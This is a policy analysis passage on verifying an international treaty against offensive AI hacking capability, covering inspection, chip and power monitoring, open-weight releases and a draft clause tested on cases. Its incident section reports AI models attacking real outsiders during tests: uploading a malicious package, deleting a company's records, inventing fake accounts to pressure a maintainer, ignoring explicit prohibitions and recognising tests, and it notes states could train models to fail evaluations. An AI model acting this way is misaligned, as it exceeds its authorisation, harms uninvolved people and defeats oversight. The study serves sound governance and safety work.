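The main argument against inspecting cyber weapons, according to Roguski, is that inspection makes them useless. A cyber weapon usually works only while its target has an unrepaired flaw, so its value depends on secrecy. Inspecting it means reading its code, and once other states know the code, they can fix the flaw and update their security software to recognise the payload. Roguski notes that even states with a policy of reporting flaws to software makers report only about 90% of those they find. In 2017 a White House official called demands for immediate disclosure "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

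This is a weak objection for weapons the treaty bans, since disarmament is the point of the treaty. It is much stronger if police and intelligence services may keep some exploits, as governments would insist. Inspectors can't tell whether an exploit is permitted without examining it, so they would ruin lawful exploits along with banned ones.

Inspectors may be able to check code without reading it. A state could deposit a hash of each tool, which is a short string of characters computed from the tool's file. The hash does not reveal the file, but if the tool later turned up in an attack, investigators could show that the state had held it. A dishonest state could leave out the tool's hash, or change one character of the tool's code, which would produce a different hash. For policing a ban on certain AI research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests having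 an AI system read an organisation's code and give inspectors only its findings about compliance. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the system had seen the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

Neither method deals with Roguski's second argument, which is that the code could be on any computer, whereas missiles and chemical plants occupy particular sites. Inspectors would therefore need access to a government's entire network, and Roguski thinks no state would accept that.

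Challenge inspections would fail for a similar reason. A delay of up to 108 hours is tolerable at a chemical site partly because inspectors can check the vehicles that leave, but someone can delete a program or send it abroad in seconds.

### Copying and concealment

Arms treaties often rely on counting. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors under START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, permanently monitored certain facilities and inspected every vehicle and container big enough to hold an item the treaty limited. Chemical inspectors can similarly compare what a plant made with what it used, sold and stored. If three tonnes are missing, the plant must account for them.

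Copying a program leaves no shortfall in the holder's inventory to explain, because the original is still there. The US National Security Agency still had EternalBlue after it leaked. Because programs can be copied this way, inspectors could not verify the destruction of cyber weapons as the OPCW did for declared chemical stockpiles. They could watch an official erase a disk, but they could not establish that it held the last copy.

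Code is much easier to hide than a large AI model because it is far smaller. Stuxnet was about 500 kilobytes, and many exploits are far smaller than that. Large AI models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. For a rough comparison, the table assumes a model with one trillion weights, each taking up one byte.

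| Item | Size | Storage or transport needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that Syria declared | 1,300 tonnes | 65 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each |
| A small stock of sarin | 1 tonne | Five 200-litre drums |
| Stuxnet | 500 kilobytes | A tiny fraction of a memory stick |
| Weights of a large AI model | 1 terabyte | One pocket-sized drive |

The drive that holds the model could instead hold two million programs the size of Stuxnet. Sending the model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices have, would take a little over two hours.

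Inspectors would find it hard to tell a team that attacks networks from one that defends them by looking at the people, because both use the same kinds of computers, have much the same training and read the same reports of new flaws. Written orders or interviews might reveal the difference, and the chemical convention already allows inspectors to interview a plant's staff. However, if a military unit does both jobs, its staff could truthfully describe their defensive work and leave out the rest.

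### Testing a model without reading it

Testing an AI model is the closest equivalent to taking a sample. Inspectors could give the model a practice network to break into and record how far it gets. They would not need a copy of the weights, so the developer could keep the weights secret.

Testing a model avoids much of Roguski's first objection, because the test shows that the model can find flaws without revealing which ones its owner has already found with it. Other states also can't make the model useless by patching one flaw, because it can look for another.

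The value of a test depends on the inspectors' access, though. A state could present a weaker model than the one its hackers use, or train a model to fail. The model may also recognise the test, and Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Inspectors therefore learn something definite if a model breaks into the practice network, but much less if it fails. Neither result shows what the owner intends to use the model for.

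### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Frontier AI depends more on physical infrastructure than ordinary malware does. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable models, and those chips need buildings, power and cooling. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) argues that export controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce, and suggests controlling AI chips, the technology for making them or cloud infrastructure instead.

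New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Three firms make the high-speed memory. A treaty body could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre.

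Existing chips are harder to find. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, but might leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways to check where exported chips are. Site visits are established but invasive, and video tours are somewhat less invasive. A newer method, which requires no visit, measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

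*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections of data centres as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count the chips and check that nobody had moved any since the last visit.

To find undeclared data centres, inspectors would need outward signs such as cooling equipment. These become less distinctive as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia:

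| Size of site | Power used | What is visible from outside | Prospect of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | Good, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much worse |
| 100 H100s | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

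The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and none below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten still don't rule out that a state that works hard at it could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Hackers could do a lot with a site much smaller than any in the table. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the trillion-weight model, and 16 would leave some memory free for running it. Those 16 chips would use about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as six electric kettles. Controls on chips could therefore make it hard to train a new frontier model in secret, but would do much less to stop someone from running a stolen one.

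### What records of computation can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for checking how states use AI chips. The plan has six layers of checks, each of which could catch violations that the others missed. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

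These layers should confirm that declared computing was what the operator said it was, and reveal computing that nobody declared. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

The plan covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues warn that smaller uses could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. If sensors can measure the work done in a data centre with 10,000 chips to within 1%, they could miss work that occupies 100 chips, enough to run six copies of the trillion-weight model.

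Several experiments in late 2026 tested parts of this approach. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia chip. They recorded the chip while it trained and ran 17 AI models and did 25 other kinds of work. Using five seconds of data, their software distinguished between training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Disguised training was sometimes harder to recognise, and the results may not apply to other chips.

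Putting one meter on a whole building would be much easier for an inspector. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute readings, or about three a day. Combining a day's readings reduces that rate. The method has not been tested at a real data centre, and it "detects a periodic schedule, not training itself", so other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

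*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses a narrower question, whether a chip is doing anything besides its declared work. The verifier records the chip's current during that work and later looks for departures from the recording. The method fails if the recording is incomplete or the operator has corrupted it, for example by running hidden training during the recording.

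These experiments are encouraging for a treaty that limits training, but a ban on offensive AI cyber capability mostly concerns what people do with finished models. The sensors can sometimes show that a chip is running a model, but not whether the model is writing an exploit for a bank's own testers or for a thief, because the computation may be identical. Baker and colleagues warn that finding a data centre is much easier than working out what its operator does with it.

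To learn about purpose, inspectors would have to see what people ask a model to do and what it does in response. Scher discusses using automated filters to examine this material, as many AI companies already do. Proving to foreign inspectors that the filters had covered every request would be much harder. Because running a model takes few chips, the method would give high confidence only if nearly all relevant chips were monitored.

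Governments and companies would also object to the exposure, as the United States did when it rejected the draft protocol to the biological convention. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept more transparency on AI only if they think the danger justifies it. An intelligence service would probably refuse regardless of the danger, because its requests to a model would reveal its targets.

Checks that rely on people may reveal more about purpose than sensors do, since a member of a hacking team may know who the target is and why. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert AI projects. A treaty could reward informants and offer their families asylum. A US programme for reporting financial crime already gives informants 10 to 30% of the money the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a small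 hacking team has few people who might talk, and Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods would work reliably for small-scale use.

### Draft treaties on AI

Several groups have put such methods into draft treaties, mostly to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. The most developed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

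MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty of 15 articles, the first of which is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would prohibit states from building superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. MIRI thinks the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but admits that they lack the political will and that better methods of AI development could weaken it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that its writers are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration.

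MIRI's draft would do little about the hacking abilities that AI models already have. It lets people keep using existing models, and the 16 chips it leaves unmonitored are enough to run a trillion-weight model. Lowering the limit to two or three chips would stop that model, but it would bring many small research groups under inspection and still not cover smaller models. The draft might usefully slow the arrival of more capable hacking systems, but that is a different aim from banning hostile purposes.

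Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international control of AI. Four would ban training above a set limit, which ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The proposals also focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. That is a serious weakness for any cyber treaty based even partly on them, because running a hacking model takes few chips.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing from such an agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The other states would then have time to respond before it could catch up. Notice would give much less protection under a ban on hacking models, because a state that had secretly kept a copy of a banned model could start using it the day it withdrew, or earlier.

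The newest work is more cautious. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two leading AI powers might check each other's promises. It discusses oversight, technical proofs and controls on infrastructure as approaches that could complement each other. It says that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

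### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest to inspect, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer publishes the weights. Inspectors would have no complete list of who has a copy. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or run it on rented chips under a false name.

Inspectors can download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission, so they can find out fairly well what it can do. But they can't learn who else has it or what those people intend, and a purpose test requires that information.

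Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Scher says that what outsiders can learn from the open-source community is "perhaps several months behind the frontier". Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. This estimate compares countries, but it roughly indicates the open-weight lag because many leading open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best American models are closed. The gap in hacking ability may be larger or smaller.

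If the lag is seven months, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in April will be available in a downloadable open model around November. After the Salisbury attack, adding Novichok agents to the chemical convention's schedules took 27 months. An inspection system that took that long to cover a new closed model would start work about 20 months after open models had caught up.

The best time to intervene is before release, while only the developer has the model's weights. A treaty could require developers to test a model's hacking ability and let another body check the results before the weights are published. States would have to agree on what score is too high, and they might disagree strongly, since security teams in poorer countries often depend on open models. The rule would also not affect models already in circulation.

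A delay could still be useful, because defenders who get a capable model seven months before everyone else can use it to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find with the open version. This helps only if people install the fixes, which many organisations had not done when NotPetya struck.

### Tracing an attack afterwards

Roguski proposes strengthening the rules on how states behave instead of inspecting cyber weapons, and enforcing those rules mainly by publicly naming attackers and imposing sanctions. This avoids the secrecy problem, because attackers expose their code when they use it. Investigators can examine the victim's computers without the accused state's permission.

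Purpose is also easier to judge after an attack. An exploit that has shut down a hospital has a known target and effect, while one sitting in a file could be for almost anything. Even after an attack, though, the attacker may have hit the hospital by accident.

The main drawback is that the harm has already happened. Attribution can also be slow. The United States took about seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, and nearly eight to blame Russia for NotPetya. Roguski judged in 2021 that naming and sanctioning attackers had so far done little to change their behaviour. This is partly because a government can deny involvement and refuse to hand over the hackers.

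Attackers can leave false clues as well. When malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Analysts later found that someone had forged the resemblance, and the United States charged Russian military officers with the attack in 2020. AI may make attackers harder to identify, because investigators recognise groups partly by how they write code, and groups that use the same open-weight model may produce similar code.

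Attacks that run through an AI company's servers may be easier to trace, since the company can keep records. Anthropic used its records to uncover the espionage campaign of 2025. A treaty could require large data centres to keep similar records, and require states to produce them when investigators trace an attack to one of these centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, which could help investigators check whether an operator had later altered its records. The method does not address undeclared chips, so an attacker could avoid it by using a small private system.

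A direct line between governments could also help in the first hours after an attack. In September 2026 the United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). By November the two countries were moving forward with a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). A government could use such a channel to ask whether an AI agent in its power grid belonged to the other side and, if so, to warn that the agent was out of control, but it would have no way to verify the answer.

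Checking before use and tracing attacks afterwards would work best together, because records from before an attack help identify the attacker, and a proven attack gives inspectors a reason to demand access to a particular team or data centre. But tracing attacks can't expose a state that keeps an AI system for attacking power grids and has never used it, which is the situation a ban on possession is supposed to prevent.

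## Testing a draft clause on real cases

The clause below is an illustration written for this report, and no government has proposed it. Like Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it only defines the weapon. A separate article would forbid states from developing, acquiring, keeping or transferring anything the definition covers, or from helping anyone else do so.

1. A "prohibited AI system" is a capable AI system, except where the person who holds or runs it intends it for a permitted purpose, and only as long as its targets, its users and the findings they keep are consistent with that purpose.
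2. A "capable AI system" is an AI model, together with the software through which someone runs it, that can complete a realistic intrusion into a computer network without human help. "Findings" are the vulnerabilities, exploits and access to other people's systems that it produces.
3. The permitted purposes are ordinary computing that attacks no system; authorised testing; vulnerability research on the researcher's own copies of software, with a report of each flaw to the software's maker within 90 days; defence of a system at its owner's request; and police operations under a judge's warrant.
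4. For ten years after this treaty takes effect, the permitted purposes also include intelligence gathering by a state agency that only reads and copies data, and attacks on military targets during an armed conflict.
5. Every other purpose is forbidden, including entering a computer system without its owner's permission and disabling or destroying civilian systems.

The draft clause replaces the chemical convention's "types and quantities" with targets, users and findings. Findings are the closest match to a stock of chemicals because they pile up, and a holder of thousands of unreported security flaws would need to explain why it hasn't reported them. The clause is weakest for a system that nobody has used yet, because there are no targets or findings to examine.

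Each case below also tests two simpler rules: a list of forbidden exploits and attack programs, and a capability limit that would forbid any AI system, whatever its purpose, that scores above a set level on a hacking test.

### Project Glasswing and its unfixed flaws

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could find flaws before attackers had equally capable models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

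These partners are an easy case because a company that searches its own code can also repair it. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and confirmed about 91% as real. But people have to check each flaw, write it up and repair it, and they could not keep pace with the model:

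| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model, including unchecked ones | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). The November total of flaws found comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

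VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard showed 629. In September, its researcher had found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, considers some of VulnCheck's criticism sound and some of it a misreading. By either count, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws.

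Most of the draft clause is easy to apply here. The purpose is vulnerability research, and Anthropic works on copies of open-source programs. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed software only where the company has authorisation to study it. The users are organisations that Anthropic has chosen.

The project would have struggled to report its findings on time, because the clause allows 90 days to report each flaw. If a tenth of the 23,019 flaws found by May were false alarms, about 13,500 of the rest would still have been unreported in November, more than five months later, even after excluding those that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. A project meant for defence would therefore have missed the deadline thousands of times.

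That is a fault in the draft, because meeting the deadline would have done harm. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Volunteers who received tens of thousands of unchecked reports would struggle to find the serious ones.

The 90 days should therefore start when a person confirms the flaw. In May Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported, a far more manageable number. A dishonest holder could then avoid the deadline by never checking anything, so the rule would also need a limit on the queue of unchecked flaws. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day between May and November. At that rate, the 30,000 or so still waiting would take about four years to clear, and a chemical plant holding four years' worth of stock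 would look suspicious.

This store of unfixed flaws is not a prohibited stockpile while Anthropic keeps reporting the flaws to the people who can fix them, although a thief who copied it would have ways into a great deal of widely used software. The US National Security Agency, by contrast, kept EternalBlue for its own use. Anthropic's store would become a prohibited stockpile if the company stopped reporting the flaws or let an intelligence service search it for useful ones.

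An inspector would have some evidence, because Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding's details. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking outsiders to trust it. Outsiders still have to trust it about its partners' findings, because, according to KIberblick, only the open-source work can be measured from outside.

A list would have had no effect on Glasswing, since nobody can list a flaw before finding it. A capability limit might have banned the project's model because of its high test scores. Defenders and attackers would then both have kept their weaker tools until somebody ignored the limit.

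### AI models that attacked outsiders by mistake

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to retrieve secret data from a practice network. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

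In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

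The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had deliberately switched on internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* states that 10 of 122 test runs included actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 was the model in nine of those runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most serious run, in which the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

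The draft clause is hard to apply here because neither Anthropic nor AISI wanted its systems to attack outsiders. Both pass the clause's test of intention, since they intended the systems for authorised testing, but they fail its test on targets, since the outsiders had given no permission. Read literally, the clause would mean that AISI held a prohibited weapon from the moment its agent attacked the maintainer, and that the British government broke the treaty without meaning to. If the clause excludes accidents, there was no violation, and the treaty would do nothing for the maintainer.

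The chemical convention rarely faces this problem because chemicals don't choose targets. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Governments treated it as an industrial disaster, since nobody had set out to poison the city. AISI's agent, by contrast, picked out one person and invented identities to deceive them. To the maintainer, this looked like a deliberate attack. The criterion assumes there is someone with a purpose, and the only people involved here had an innocent one.

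A clause that applied the criterion to the model's own purpose would have to rely on poor evidence. In July Anthropic reported that its models had attacked because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes suggesting that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone real, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

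An investigator who relied on the model's answers would get its behaviour wrong, and observing that behaviour would not show what it was for. Punishing model weights would also make no sense, so the treaty has to hold a person, company or state responsible. There are two established ways to do that without proving a hostile purpose.

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever runs the system is liable for the damage it causes, however careful they were. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects applies this rule to states. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars without anyone having to prove it had been careless.

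Strict liability suits AI because victims can't see inside the tester's laboratory. It would also make a government pay for an attack it ordered, even if it claimed that its agent had strayed during a test.

The main objection to requiring payment is that a company that had to pay for every intrusion it found might search less thoroughly. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 of its own test records, and later widened the search to 481 million. Payment also does little in cases like AISI's, where there was no measurable damage.

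#### A duty of care

Under a duty of care, testers would break the treaty only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. AISI would probably fall partly short of that standard. It left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. In its favour, it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a report a week later.

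Anthropic would probably fail too. TechSpot reports that the company blamed a "failure of operational security" and that the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding. A simple check could have revealed it. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not identify it until at least August.

The standard must not depend on what other testers usually do. Open internet access was common practice, so such a standard would have excused AISI. Written instructions are worth requiring but are not enough. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, but Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an outright prohibition. Monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to classify everything as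 simulated. Cutting the system off from outside networks is the most reliable precaution.

A duty of care is the better test for whether someone has broken the treaty, and strict liability is better for deciding who pays. The draft could combine them in a further paragraph:

6. Whoever runs a capable AI system must isolate it from systems outside its permitted purpose, monitor it, and report any entry into such systems within 72 hours. Failure to do so violates this treaty. The state responsible must pay for any damage, whether or not anyone was at fault.

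With that addition, an honest accident would not turn a testing institute's model into a prohibited weapon. But accident becomes a weaker excuse as testers learn how models behave. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a tempting outside target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to that target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. Anyone who now gives Mythos 5 an open connection and no limits can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

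The low rates offer limited reassurance. The newer Anthropic models often recognised the exercise as a test of their conduct, so they might behave worse elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated in 89% of runs.

A list would not have helped in either set of incidents, because the models improvised. A capability limit is more awkward, because officials can't enforce one without running tests like these. They would have to exempt the testers, whose systems attacked outsiders.

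### The open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

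The company measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Most of the improvement evidently did not depend on the removed material, and probably came from better general programming ability. A developer may be unable to build a strong coding model without also making it fairly strong at hacking.

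K3.1 Pro very likely counts as a capable AI system under the draft, because even the older K3 completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed. British and American government testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits. In the same tests, however, K3 failed in all 41 tasks to take control of the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, while the strongest closed models succeeded in about 20 on average.

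Moonshot's purpose is easy to accept because it sells a coding assistant and gave up some performance to make misuse harder. Under the draft clause, the company could lawfully hold the model on its own servers.

The conventions judge each holder separately, so everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro would need a permitted purpose of their own. Running the same file could be lawful for a security team in Nairobi but not for a ransomware gang. The rule is clear enough, but it is almost impossible to enforce against people nobody can identify.

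It is harder to say whether Moonshot may publish the weights at all. A chemical company usually knows its customers. Before a member state exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the convention, it must get a certificate from that country's government stating what the chemical is for and who will use it. Anyone can download openly released weights without a certificate, and Moonshot can't take them back. Moonshot must know that some of the people who download them are criminals, though it doesn't know which.

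The draft can be read either way on whether knowing that much counts as helping them. If it does, the draft bans every open release of a capable system. If helping instead requires knowledge of a particular criminal, as in the prosecution of Frans van Anraat for supplying Iraq, it bans hardly any. A drafter should not leave that choice to a court.

For open releases, a capability limit works better than a test of purpose, because the developer cannot control what a model is used for after release. Any outside test before release should include a version of the model retrained for attack. AISI found in October 2026 that removing dangerous data from open biological models was effective but might not survive such retraining. Hacking models may differ, but anyone who downloads one can try retraining it.

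A clause that allows any model adding little to what is already public would eventually allow a very dangerous one, because each release could go slightly further than the last while looking harmless. K3.1 Pro might pass under such a clause, since DeepSeek's model scored higher on Moonshot's test. A fixed capability limit avoids this gradual increase, but it also blocks some models that would have made little difference. Because open models trail closed ones by only months, even a good limit on release mainly gives defenders more time.

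A list of models would be the weakest rule here. Officials could add K3, and then K3.1 Pro, but anyone can retrain a model slightly and give it a new name.

### A state intelligence operation

In the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-backed group, AI agents did most of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies. Suppose another group does the same today with its own capable AI system.

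The draft permits this for ten years if the group belongs to a state agency and only reads and copies data. Copying a foreign ministry's email would be lawful under the draft. The ministry could still expel diplomats and prosecute any spies it caught, as states do now, but it could not accuse the other government of keeping a prohibited weapon.

A private contractor would fall outside the exception. Documents leaked in 2024 from the Chinese company i-Soon showed that such firms hack for the state. Excluding contractors would not hold back a determined government for long, since it could give them official posts.

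The clause has a worse gap, because an agency that copied a chemical manufacturer's designs and passed them to a domestic competitor would also be "only reading and copying". The 2015 promise between the United States and China would have forbidden that. The clause needs a similar condition that the agency may not give what it copies to companies for commercial advantage. Investigators would then have to trace where the data went after the theft, which is much harder than showing that it was stolen.

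The test of findings is more useful against preparations for sabotage. Suppose investigators discover that the agency has kept hidden access to a ministry's mail server and to the controls of a water plant. Access to the mail server fits the agency's claimed purpose, but the agency would have to explain its access to the water plant, even if its agents have only read files there.

When the ten years end, the whole operation becomes unlawful unless states renew the exception. Some states would probably stop using AI for this work, while others would continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

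A list would barely affect an agency that can write new exploits whenever it needs them. A capability limit would be much stricter than the draft, because the agency could not lawfully hold the system even for spying. That strictness would appeal to the victims but lead major powers to refuse the limit. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce it, since an agency can run a trillion-weight model on 16 chips.

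### Results

The draft results below include the changes that the cases made necessary.

| Case | Draft clause | List of exploits and attack programs | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Lawful while Anthropic keeps reporting flaws, if the deadline starts at confirmation | No effect on newly found flaws | Could ban the model and deprive defenders of it |
| 2026 test incidents | Not a prohibited weapon, but probably a breach of the added duty of care | Misses attacks that a model improvises | Must exempt the tests in which the incidents happened |
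| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot may hold it; each user needs a permitted purpose; publication needs a separate capability limit | Fails once someone retrains or renames the model | Could block publication, but not recall existing copies |
| State intelligence operation | Lawful for ten years if an agency only copies data and gives companies no commercial advantage | Little effect on a service that writes its own exploits | Unlawful from the start, but very hard to verify |
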